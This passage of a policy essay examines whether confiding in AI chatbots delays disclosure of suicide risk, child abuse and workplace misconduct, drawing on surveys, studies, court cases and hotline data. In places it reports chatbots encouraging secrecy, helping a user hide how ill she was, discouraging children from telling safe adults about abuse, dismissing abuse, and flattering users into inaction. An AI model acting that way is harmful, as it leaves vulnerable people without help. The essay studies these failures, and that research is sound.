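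The people who receive the alerts also need time and skill to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a report on school monitoring, warned in an Associated Press story in Newsday that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors.

### Police visits and forced treatment

The most serious harm from an alert is likely to come from the response to it. A frightened parent may call the police, who may then visit to check on the person. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research showing that police involvement in mental health crises can end in arrests, injuries and shootings.

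There is no good estimate of how often a police visit goes wrong. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports that 21% of people killed in encounters with police in the United States had a mental illness or a substance use disorder, while at most 5% of the population has a serious and persistent mental illness. The first group is defined much more broadly, so the two percentages aren't comparable. The figures also leave out visits that ended safely, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of a visit.

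First-hand accounts of crisis care vary widely. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, a participant called Phoenix describes being beaten and handcuffed by officers who asked no questions, and meeting two others who "treated me like a person." Most participants described ambulance crews more favourably than police.

Some visits lead to involuntary hospitalisation. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied its effects in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where friends and relatives make nearly half of the referrals and police usually take the person to hospital. A doctor there decides whether to admit them against their will. Some doctors admit patients much more readily than others, and chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees. The study could therefore estimate the effect of admission on patients whom some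 doctors would admit and others would send home.

For these patients, admission raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It also raised the chance of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Patients lost work and earnings, and more of them went into homeless shelters, which may partly explain the harm.

The study is preliminary and covers one county, and its main measure combines suicides with overdoses. It also doesn't show what happens to patients whom every doctor would admit, and hospitalization may save some of their lives. But a lower threshold for alerts would mainly add people whose need for admission is doubtful, and the study is some of the best evidence that forcing such people into hospital can do more harm than good.

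### Alerts to a hostile parent

An alert can do harm even if nobody calls the police and no parent is violent. For example, a parent who learns that a son is suicidal may demand to know why and discover that he is gay. Newsday reports that advocates worry monitoring software in schools poses particular risks to LGBTQ students.

Reviewers are badly placed to spot when a parent is dangerous. A girl who is afraid of her father may have written about him in a different conversation, or not at all. Alerts about teenagers go to parents by default, so extending them to more teenagers would reach more dangerous parents as well as more supportive ones.

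### Would people stop confiding?

Stacey Freedenthal predicted on Speaking of Suicide that if ChatGPT starts notifying the police, hotline staff or others, far fewer suicidal people will confide in it. Nobody seems to have measured this for chatbots, but fear of being put in hospital already keeps many people from being honest with their therapists.

For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, researchers interviewed patients who had told a clinic that they had no suicidal thoughts and then attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason they gave for not speaking up was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). Some people who hide suicidal thoughts out of this fear are therefore in danger.

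Others tell a professional only part of the truth. A participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist that she had thought about suicide but not how close she was to acting. People who knew that a chatbot might raise an alarm could do the same, and those in most danger would then send it only milder messages.

Unclear rules can make the fear worse. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was reluctant to be honest with a university counsellor because she was studying out of state and didn't know the reporting laws. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, 34.4% of the TikTok videos studied presented disclosure as leading to punishment. Those videos aren't a representative sample, but they may shape what viewers expect if they tell someone.

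The people in these studies may also differ from ChatGPT's users. In a dissertation on therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts, Blanchard notes that the sample had too few men and minority participants, who may have different reasons to fear a police visit.

There is less evidence about helplines. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* reports that there is still little research on how the public sees the line. A survey it cites found that 6% of people in serious distress had used 988, compared with 0.2% of those with no distress. The survey did not establish how many people had avoided the line for fear of the police.

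### What people at risk prefer

The closest evidence on chatbots comes from the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. In it, 21.3% of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared telling a professional, but only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the care system as their most important reason. This suggests that possible alerts to professionals might put off fewer people than Freedenthal expects.

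But an alert to a relative raises the participants' most common worry, burdening another person. Someone who talks to ChatGPT to avoid burdening his mother would see an alert to her as what he was trying to prevent, even if he trusts her completely.

Participants at higher risk were also less keen on replies that offered crisis resources or a human. Their scores from ranking six replies can be converted back into average ranks, where a lower number means a more popular reply. Each score is the difference between the two ranks.

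| Participants | Score | Average rank of resources or a human | Average rank of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the score, because the six ranks always average 3.5. None of the replies seems to have involved telling a relative or the police without the user's agreement. People at higher risk might like such a reply much less.

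The better alerts work, the more people they can deter from confiding and still do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of suicidal people who confide in a chatbot that only makes referrals get help from a person. Suppose also that alerts raise this to 15% among those who still confide, but that only 5% of those who stop confiding get help. Alerts would then help more people overall as long as fewer than half stopped confiding. If alerts raised the rate only to 12%, the limit would be about 29%. It would be lower still if the people in most danger were the first to stop, or if false alarms did much harm.

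A company could look for signs that alerts discourage people from confiding by offering alerts prominently to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half later disclosed suicidal thoughts. A lower number among those offered alerts would suggest that alerts had this effect, though it could also mean that some had found help and felt better.

### Who else could read the chats?

False alarms harm people's privacy even when reviewers dismiss all of them. In the first example, strangers would read the private messages of about 12 million people a week who were not planning suicide. These messages would include fiction, questions from worried friends, and memories of past crises.

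People may also fear that their chats will be used in court. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found 12 legal cases in which chat histories had been used. The newspaper described chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police and opponents in lawsuits can seek, according to *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (Slashdot, 2026). *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026) explains that these records are starting to be used as evidence in civil lawsuits, where each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A mother who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts might worry that her former husband's lawyer would ask for the log in a custody dispute.

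Courts have treated these records inconsistently. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude, according to *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026). Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that a Texas court protected someone's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. Both cases concerned legal matters, so neither settles how a court would treat a conversation about suicide.

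Sam Altman has called for a new legal privilege that would let people keep their conversations with AI out of court. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that talking to an AI should be as confidential as talking to a therapist, a doctor or a lawyer. This could remove one reason people stay silent. It would also benefit his company, OpenAI, which would probably have to answer fewer demands for records.

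A legal privilege protecting chatbot conversations from courts wouldn't stop OpenAI's reviewers from reading a flagged conversation or the company from alerting a parent. It could therefore coexist with alerts, as it does in therapy, where confidentiality has exceptions and some places impose a legal duty to warn. But users might wrongly assume that a conversation protected from courts is secret from everyone.

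Civil liberties groups object to monitoring itself, and their best-documented complaints concern schools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that Gaggle misunderstands context and keeps the details of its software secret, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF dismisses the figure because the company devised the measure itself. The same complaint would apply to any AI company that announced how many lives its alerts had saved without publishing how many were false alarms.

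Alert systems also create records that can leak. When reporters asked a school district in Vancouver, Washington, what Gaggle had flagged, officials accidentally gave them links to screenshots without password protection, according to New West Record. In some, pupils described suicide attempts.

### The case against a silent listener

The reply to all these objections is that a listener who never tells anyone can't protect a person who is about to die. Laura Reiley wrote that ChatGPT helped her daughter Sophie "build a black box" that hid how ill she was. The conversation's privacy did Sophie little good if it kept away people who would have driven across several states to help her.

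Freedenthal accepts that chatbots have harmed some users, but thinks a suicidal person is better off confiding in a safe chatbot than in nobody. A reader called Kristin replied on Freedenthal's website that she shouldn't assume chatbots are safe, because they had given people dangerous advice and encouraged them to keep secrets. Freedenthal answered that once chatbots meet minimum safety conditions, adults should be able to talk to them about suicidal thoughts without fear of losing their autonomy.

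Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different users in mind. Privacy matters most for people who would tell nobody if the chatbot might report them. The case for silence is much weaker for someone who would confide anyway, like Adam, who apparently wanted his family to notice. A single rule will fail one of these groups, so it makes sense to let people choose where possible.

### Designs that ease the conflict

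Consent in advance, as in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, respects that choice and lets people keep alerts from going to a relative they fear. It could also make alarms more accurate. If 1.5% of the people who sign up are in danger in a given week, ten times the rate for all users, 59% of the alarms from the classifier in the first example would be correct, instead of 12%. The rate would be that high only if people at risk were much more likely to sign up than others. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting up the feature may be hard for someone already in crisis. OpenAI could invite everyone to choose a contact when they open an account, while most of them are well.

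Warning people before any alert is sent means it won't surprise them. In *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat people with military connections describe telling clients early on that suicidal thoughts don't automatically lead to hospital, and that the clinician would discuss any admission with them first. The clinicians say this helps, but their accounts don't show that more clients opened up. Varadarajan's participants rated the importance of clarity about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5 on average, slightly above detecting a crisis at 4.16.

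The chatbot could also ask a direct question before it raises an alarm. A novelist could explain that the suicidal character is invented, so a reviewer wouldn't have to read the chapter. But Luca Cella Walker told ChatGPT that his questions were for research, and many people in danger would deny it to a chatbot that might report them, as patients deny it to doctors. A denial should therefore lower concern but not always end it.

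Notices that leave out the conversation protect the user's privacy, but they make false alarms harder to recognise. If a mother saw the message that triggered the alert, she might realise at once that her daughter was quoting a song, but with only a warning she has to assume the worst and may call the police.

Users could settle some of this in advance by deciding what a notice may include and what they want the contact to do. One person might let ChatGPT disclose that they had mentioned a plan, and ask the contact to phone first, then visit, and call an ambulance only if nobody answers the door. The contact might still panic and call the police, but would know what the user wanted.

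## Do victims of abuse tell chatbots instead of people who must report it?

Choosing a contact in advance suits an adult who has somebody safe to name, but an abused child may live with the abuser and depend on someone outside the family to notice. In the United States, teachers, doctors and some other outsiders are mandated reporters, who must by law tell the authorities when they suspect child abuse. More than a dozen states, including Florida and Texas, put this duty on everyone. ChatGPT has no such duty, so if a girl tells it about her violent father instead of telling her teacher, the abuse may go unreported. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

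### How abuse comes to light

Children seldom describe abuse in one clear statement, and some never tell anyone. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) summarises decades of research showing that children hint, reveal a little at a time, ask whether something is normal, say that it happened to a friend, or take back what they have said. Teachers have a good chance of connecting these signs because they see the same child almost every day. They can also spot a bruise that the child never mentions.

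Adult survivors mostly tell people who have no duty to report. *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* describes interviews with 51 adults, 37 of whom had told someone. Of those, 81% had told friends and 68% family, but only 14% the police. The sample is small and mostly female, but it suggests that adults who confide in a chatbot instead of a person would usually have told a friend.

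### What happened when schools closed

When Florida closed its schools on 16 March 2020, children lost contact with mandated reporters at school. *Suffering in Silence* (Baron, Goldstein and Wallace, 2020) found that the state received about 15,000 fewer allegations of abuse, neglect or abandonment that March and April than past trends predicted, a shortfall of 27%. That implies roughly 41,000 allegations instead of the expected 56,000.

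The researchers expected the stress of the pandemic to increase abuse, so they attributed the fall to people reporting less of it. But children were also seeing fewer doctors, neighbours and relatives. The team used detailed data on school districts' staffing and spending to estimate how much of the fall was due to school closures, and concluded that most of it was.

Schools were open for the first half of March, so the 27% probably understates the effect of a full month's closure. *Child Abuse Reports Fall in Florida, Raising Concerns about At-Risk Kids* (O'Donnell, 2020) reported that calls to the state's abuse hotline in April were 40% lower than a year earlier. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers estimated that 212,500 allegations were missing nationwide, assuming that other states resembled Florida. Some of those allegations would have been unfounded.

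Chatbots remove far fewer chances to detect abuse than school closures did, because they can replace only what a child would have told an adult. A boy who tells ChatGPT that his stepfather hits him still goes to school the next morning, where a teacher may see the bruise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that schools make 20% of the 56,000 allegations Florida expects over two months, that a third of these begin with something a child said, and that chatbots displace a tenth of those conversations. The state would lose about 370 reports, or 0.7% of the total. Ordinary year-to-year changes would hide a loss that small, so steady totals can't rule out displacement.

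### How many victims tell a chatbot?

The most useful figures on children come from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. Of these, 27% reported an "online sexual interaction," meaning that an adult or another child had sent them sexual messages or nude images, asked them for a nude image, or pressed them to appear on camera in a sexually explicit way.

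When Thorn asked these children what they did in response, 15% said they had told a chatbot or sought guidance from one, and 46% had told a friend, parent or other trusted adult. Thorn also asked whom they had turned to for support, and 9% (about 24 children) said a chatbot, while 20% said no one.

The children could give more than one answer, but Thorn doesn't say how many of those who told a chatbot also told a person. It already has the data to work out how many told only a chatbot, though some of those children would have told no one if they hadn't had a chatbot.

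The share who told no one was the same as in 2024, but the share who told no person may have risen. Thorn first listed chatbots as an answer in 2025, and a child who had told only a chatbot would probably choose that answer instead of "no one." If none of the 9% who told a chatbot had also told a person, the share who told no person would be at least 29%.

In Thorn's survey, 21% of children aged 9 to 12 who had had an online sexual interaction told no one about it, a share that had never exceeded 11% in the five previous surveys. Fewer than 100 children were in this group, so the 21% represents about 20 children at most. Thorn has no evidence that chatbots caused the increase.

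Embarrassment and fear of judgement are likelier explanations for victims' silence. Of the children who told no one about an online sexual interaction, 45% gave embarrassment or fear of judgement as a reason, up 16 percentage points in a year. A private chatbot might appeal to these children, as it did to the adults in Varadarajan's survey who feared judgement. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) says its survey doesn't directly show why children turn to AI.

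The survey is weak evidence about abuse at home. It asked about online harm, and Thorn recruited the children through their parents, who had to consent. A parent who was abusing a child would have had good reason to refuse.

British charities have also seen children turning to chatbots. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), 15% of children who had used a chatbot said they would rather talk to one than to a real person. *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026) reports that between April and September 2025, Childline, a helpline run by the children's charity NSPCC, held 367 counselling sessions in which AI came up, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024. The count leaves out children who talked only to a chatbot, because every session was with a human counsellor.

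According to the NSPCC, Childline's sessions about online sexual abuse and exploitation rose by 36% to 2,444 in the year to March 2026. As with calls to 988, the rise shows that use of the helpline has not collapsed, but some children may still be telling chatbots instead.

Less is known about adults. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026), an article for a survivors' charity, cites an American survey of 645 people, including 259 survivors of sexual assault. At least one in four used chatbots to help process their experiences. Holden doesn't name the survey or say whether these people had also told anyone else.

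### How chatbots answer a child who hints at abuse

In August 2026, Egal and Taskin wrote five scripts based on research into how children disclose abuse, and tried each on six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, DeepSeek and Copilot. They tested whether any would ask the kind of open question that a trained interviewer asks after a partial disclosure. None did in any of the 30 conversations.

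| What the "child" wrote | What the chatbots did |
|---|---|
| Could no longer sleep in the dark | All six treated it as a sleep problem |
| Was slow with homework because "mums bf was in a mood again" | Five sympathised and returned to the homework, and Grok ignored the remark |
| Asked whether it counts if someone hits you only when drinking, then said to forget it | Three maintained that it mattered, and three let it drop |
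| Hated it when "he" came home late, then asked the chatbot to be a best friend | Most noticed the unease, and one suggested a crisis line |
| Said a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret | All six recognised the harm and refused to help hide it |

The chatbots did best when the child stated the abuse outright and said it was happening to somebody else. When the child mentioned trouble at home in passing, the chatbots replied kindly and moved on. DeepSeek told the child who had asked about being hit that it believed the matter was "not deep."

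The test is small, with only one conversation per script for each chatbot, and the versions tested included a lightweight model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Some of the scripts are also very ambiguous. Most children who are afraid of the dark are not being abused, and it would be absurd to raise an alarm about every one of them. But asking "What happened?" does almost no harm if the answer is innocent, and the companies could improve their chatbots by having them ask it, without alerting anyone.

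Egal and Taskin blame the way the industry defines safety. They examined 174 categories of harm from 17 safety systems, policies and tests, and could classify 144. Of these, 104 concerned what the chatbot wrote, 25 what the user was trying to do, and 15 the user's own situation. None covered a user describing harm that someone else was doing to them. Child abuse appeared often, but as something a chatbot must not produce or assist. A company that tests only for those categories won't learn how its chatbot responds to a child who describes being abused.

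Through Childline conversations, the NSPCC has heard of worse replies, in which chatbots discouraged young people from telling safe adults about abuse or told a child that the experience wasn't abuse. Martin doesn't say how many cases there were, so it's unclear how common such replies are.

### When a chatbot is the first to call it abuse

A victim may not realize they are being abused, and a chatbot can be the first to tell them. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 American social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people about chatbot replies. In one invented case, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One participant praised a reply that noted the age difference and told the child it was not okay. Others were alarmed by a reply that helped with the gift and ignored the danger.

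Some survivors who confide in a chatbot later tell a person. eWEEK's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* reports that survivors have been phoning British support services and saying that ChatGPT referred them. Charities and police experts told eWEEK that some people first use the chatbot to put into words experiences they have struggled for years to say aloud. Without it, they might have disclosed the abuse much later or never. The services' impressions aren't enough to determine which, and the services don't hear from survivors who told only ChatGPT.

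A human listener isn't always better. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, a Finnish woman said that a counselling clinic or a church worker would tell a victim to try to get along with her partner, but "the bot would never respond like that." The women in the study were discussing what a chatbot might offer, so their answers are better evidence of why one appeals to them than of how well one works.

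Using the word "abuse" too early can backfire. One of Cha's participants said that young people often play down what is happening to protect themselves, and avoid labels they don't want. Another thought a girl who didn't see her relationship as violent would never call a number with "sexual assault" in its name. The same participant warned that telling children that school staff must report abuse, though true, would probably scare them out of seeking help. But if a chatbot hides the duty to report, a child may feel betrayed later. The chatbot could instead explain what a report usually leads to and mention a confidential helpline.

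### What companies have to report

US law does require online companies to report some crimes against children. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent offence involving sexual images of a child must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children into sexual activity. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police.

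OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. The total includes follow-up reports, and the company may report the same user or image more than once, so it is not a count of children or offenders. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports, if any, began with a victim describing what had happened.

The statute refers to "facts or circumstances," so the duty can apply even when a company hasn't found an image. If a boy tells ChatGPT that a man online persuaded him to send nude photographs, he is describing an offence the statute covers. OpenAI would arguably have to report this if an employee read it. But the law doesn't require the company to look for such messages, and it is unclear whether a message that only software has processed gives the company the "actual knowledge" that triggers the duty.

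The federal list doesn't cover a boy's message that his stepfather beats him. It generally doesn't cover sexual abuse at home either, unless the abuse involves images, trafficking or online enticement. A teacher who learned of either kind of abuse would have to report it, but this statute doesn't require OpenAI to. An employee who read the chat might have a personal duty to report it in a state where everyone must report abuse, though employees probably see few such messages.

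The gap is smaller for adults, because a woman whose husband hits her can usually decide whether to involve the police, though some states require doctors to report certain injuries. Even for teenagers, mandatory reporting has drawbacks. *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, an interview study of people who were sexually assaulted between the ages of 12 and 17, describes it as incompatible with survivors' needs after an assault. Requiring chatbots to report abuse, as teachers must, could drive some of these young people away from chatbots too.

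### When an alert would reach the abuser

If an abused child writes about self-harm, OpenAI's alert could go to the abuser, who might punish the child or take away the phone. Adults face a similar risk with Trusted Contact. A woman may have named her husband before he became violent, or because he insisted.

An abuser may find out what a victim told a chatbot even if no alert is sent. Most chatbots store conversations, so a man who knows his wife's password could read that she was planning to leave. *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI*, from NNEDV, an American network of domestic violence organisations, warns that AI tools can pose serious safety and privacy risks to survivors.

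Cha and colleagues suggest sending young people to vetted outside services, such as crisis lines and youth charities. A counsellor there can ask who is at home and when it is safe to call before deciding whether to involve the authorities. Egal and Taskin warn that sending every suspicion straight to child protection agencies would add referrals to a system that already receives too many, and would place the greatest burden on the families that system serves worst.

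Adults who have been abused can already turn to specialist chatbots. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline offers a chatbot called Ruth alongside its phone, text and online chat services, according to *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026). In Europe, Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues (2025), in *From needs assessment to usability testing*, evaluated AinoAid, which gives information and directs people to help. They asked users how safe and useful it felt. Checking whether those users later told someone would be a better test of early detection.

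Helplines could help answer that question. Child Helpline International (2026), whose guidelines go to more than 150 helplines, advises counsellors to ask, when appropriate, "Have you talked to an AI about this?" If counsellors also asked when the child first told the chatbot, and whether the child thought of telling a person then, they could begin to measure the delay between telling a chatbot and telling a person. Teachers and social workers could ask the same questions, so that the answers also cover children who never called a helpline.

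## Is misconduct at work reported later when employees ask a chatbot first?

Employers also depend on people telling them what they have seen. An auditor can find a forged invoice, but harassment seldom shows up in the accounts, and a missing machine guard may go unnoticed until a worker mentions it or gets hurt. Organisations learn of misconduct through audits, management checks, hotlines (now often web forms) and informal talks with managers. An employee who asks ChatGPT whether her boss's behaviour counts as harassment may be preparing to talk to a manager or avoiding that conversation.

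The evidence on workplace misconduct is much weaker than the evidence on suicide. Researchers have asked suicidal people whom they told, and families have found dated chat logs, but nobody seems to have asked employees who witnessed misconduct whether they told a chatbot first. The available evidence is limited to counts of complaints and general surveys, mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

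### How employers find out

The best figures concern fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audits and 13% for management reviews. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about a quarter of all the frauds. The examiners submitted the cases themselves, so the sample excludes frauds that were never detected.

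A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 11 months in organisations with a hotline or similar reporting system and 17 months in those without. Hotlines may not explain the whole difference, because larger organisations are more likely to have both a hotline and auditors looking for fraud. CFO Brew notes that only 24% of firms with fewer than 100 employees have a hotline, compared with 73% of all the organisations.

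Whistleblowers who told someone inside the organisation instead of using a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor (32%). A chatbot could easily replace this conversation. But managers committed 41% of the frauds in ACFE's study and owners or executives another 16%, so the supervisor is sometimes the wrong person to tell. In those cases, a chatbot that sends a worried employee to the hotline might do better than a conversation with the supervisor.

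### Two ways a chatbot could change the outcome

Suppose a clerk notices in March that a supplier has billed for deliveries she can't trace. Without a chatbot, she might have mentioned it to her manager in passing. If she asks Claude first, it may list several innocent explanations. She may then feel that she has talked it through enough, an effect Ibrahim and colleagues found with flattering AI. The company might not hear about the invoices until an auditor reports them in October, or it might never hear about them.

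The chatbot might instead tell her that untraceable deliveries can be a sign of fraud, explain that the hotline accepts anonymous reports, and help her list the dates and amounts. If she would otherwise have said nothing, the company learns of the problem months earlier. As with suicidal thoughts, the net effect depends on how many people would have spoken up without the chatbot.

### Who asks AI before a manager?

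Many employees say they now ask AI things they used to ask people. In *Redesigning Work*, a survey by the personnel software company BambooHR, 39% said they asked AI about issues they would previously have taken to human resources (HR) or operations. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of regular AI users ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and that 59% of workers ask colleagues for a second opinion less often. The figure is much lower in an Australian survey covered by Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, where one employee in seven turns to AI for work advice before asking a manager or colleague.

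These surveys don't show that people disclose misconduct to AI, because they count a question about booking parental leave the same as one about a manager who gropes people. The Australian employees' main reasons for using AI were speed, convenience and better answers, which suggests that many of their questions were routine.

Tech.co's *Managers, Move Aside. Agentic AI Is Here to Help* reports an Adobe study of workers who already used AI every week. They were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent questions they would hesitate to ask leaders. The same article reports that 68% took easy questions to AI and 4% took them to their manager. That is also a ratio of 17 to 1, so the two findings may be the same result described in different ways.

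Work stress is more relevant here, since bullying can cause it. Founder Reports' *Workers Are Skipping Their Company’s Mental Health Benefits and Talking to AI* describes a survey of 2,000 American workers, in which 42.6% had used a chatbot to talk about work stress and 10.8% had talked to a manager in the past year about what they were going through. The gap is partly due to the different time periods, because the first figure appears to cover any past use while the second covers only one year. Workers may also have rarely talked to managers about stress before chatbots existed.

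Fear could also drive people towards AI. Resume Now found that 57% of the workers it surveyed feared retaliation for asking the wrong question. It also found that 93% had used ChatGPT to prepare for a conversation, but this is weak evidence of rehearsal because such a high figure suggests the sample was probably unusual.

### Are employees complaining more?

The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed nearly 500 European executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders in August and September 2026. According to LawFuel's *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), 74% said employees were using AI more to prepare complaints, grievances or legal claims. This doesn't show that complaints increased, because employees could be using AI to write complaints they would have made anyway. The survey also found that 28% of employers had cut jobs because of AI they were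 using or expected to use, up from 13% a year earlier, and job cuts lead to disputes whether or not employees use AI to write their complaints.

British surveys have a similar weakness. Irwin Mitchell, another law firm, found that 60% of HR managers suspected AI involvement in at least one grievance, but a manager can easily mistake a careful writer for a chatbot. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* describes research on 501 employers by Gallagher, an insurance and consulting firm. Among employers that had seen more disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination, 33% named AI drafting as a contributing factor. The article also cites 537,000 open claims at employment tribunals, but 467,000 of these are "multiple" claims, which groups of workers bring together, so individuals using chatbots are unlikely to explain most of the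 backlog.

The best official figures come from Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. Dynamic Business reports that the commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year until around 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25. The commission received 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26. At that pace, the full-year total would be almost 53,000.

The Commission's president, Justice Hatcher, called AI the main cause and "the only reasonable inference which can be drawn," according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He has three good reasons:

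- Applications now often contain language that looks AI-generated.
- Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but stopped doing so at about the time that AI tools became popular.
- When he tried ChatGPT himself, it prepared an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in less than ten minutes.

HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* considers another explanation for the growth in claims, that recent reforms widened the Commission's powers. But Hatcher says the growth came from older types of claim, such as unfair dismissal.

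AI probably explains much of the growth, but perhaps not all of it. The Commission estimates that applications have risen by 70%, which would mean the additional ones make up 41% of the current total (0.7 ÷ 1.7). For AI to account for the whole rise, at least 41% of current applicants would have to be people who would not have applied without it. Russell Kennedy's *AI and the Future of Workplace Relations* (2026) mentions reports that up to two in five applicants in dismissal-related cases use AI, though the law firm thinks the real figure is likely to be higher. Some of those applicants would surely have applied anyway. The timing also fits poorly with Hatcher's explanation, since the largest yearly jump came in 2023–24, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now.

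Even if AI caused the entire rise in claims, that wouldn't show that employers learn of misconduct sooner. Most of the growth is in claims about dismissals, which people make after losing their jobs. Such a claim may reveal that a manager sacked someone for complaining about safety, but only after the complaint has failed as an early warning.

Better evidence may soon come from Australia, where people who use AI to prepare documents for the Commission have had to disclose it since 20 October 2026, according to Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop*. If people comply, the Commission could compare how often claims prepared with and without AI succeed. There seem to be no similar counts from whistleblowing charities.

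### More reports, but not earlier ones

Internal hotlines are a better source of evidence on early detection, because most people who use them still work for the organisation. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, gives the median across organisations for each measure.

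| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Share of reports substantiated | 46% | 44% |
| Days from incident to report | 8 | 8 |
| Days from report to closing the case | 21 | 28 |

Reports reached a record level, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots are drawing employees away from hotlines. However, multiplying the first two rows gives about 0.72 substantiated reports per 100 employees in 2024 and 0.73 in 2025. This estimate is rough because it combines two medians, but it suggests that almost all of the increase consisted of reports that investigators could not confirm. Some of those may still have been true, especially where the only evidence was one person's word against another's.

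The median delay before reporting hasn't changed since 2023, though far more people now use chatbots. This is mild evidence against a large effect in either direction. But a median can hide a serious problem. If one employee in ten put off a report by six months after talking to ChatGPT, the median would rise no more than if those same employees had put it off by six weeks. The figure also excludes employees who decide not to report at all.

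The 8 days are much shorter than the 12 months that a typical fraud lasts because most hotline reports concern conduct such as incivility, which the victim notices at once. A colleague may not discover a fraud until it has run for most of a year. For accounting and financial reporting, the median delay was 15 days, and in a tenth of organisations the typical report came at least 151 days after the incident. A chatbot could make the most difference in these slower cases.

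The median time that a fraud runs before detection has stayed at 12 months in the ACFE's reports since the 2022 edition. We can't yet infer much about chatbots from that, because many of the frauds in the latest edition must have begun in 2023 or earlier, before asking a chatbot about work became common.

NAVEX doesn't separate reports written with AI from the rest, so its data can't show whether AI contributed to the record. People increasingly report in writing, which makes AI easier to use. Safecall (2026), which also runs hotlines, received 71% of its reports through the web. But ACFE's figures show web reporting has grown since 2018, so the growth began well before ChatGPT existed.

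### Can a better-written complaint be harder to act on?

A chatbot can help someone who struggles to write explain what happened, but it can also obscure the facts. Gordon (2026), in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, says employees without lawyers used to write short, factual submissions and now often send long, legalistic ones with little factual detail. In Irwin Mitchell's survey, 52% of HR managers said AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve, partly because they lacked personal context. These accounts come from employers and their lawyers, who have little reason to welcome a well-argued complaint. A harassment complaint may also be true even if it cites the wrong law.

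Longer complaints could also delay detection in cases where nobody used AI, because a serious report may wait behind weaker ones. Investigators took a week longer to close a typical case in 2025, though NAVEX suggests other possible causes, including complex cases, staff cuts and the extra checks that investigators' own AI tools require.

Chatbots could avoid some of this by asking what an investigator would ask, such as when the misconduct happened, who saw it and whether there is an email about it. A short list of dates and witnesses would usually be more useful than a long explanation of employment law.

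### A company account or a personal one?

An employee who confides in a chatbot at work may be sharing what she says with her employer without realising it. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that Microsoft's software audits every interaction with Copilot, its AI assistant. The software also copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. OpenAI's logs for business customers also record prompts and responses.

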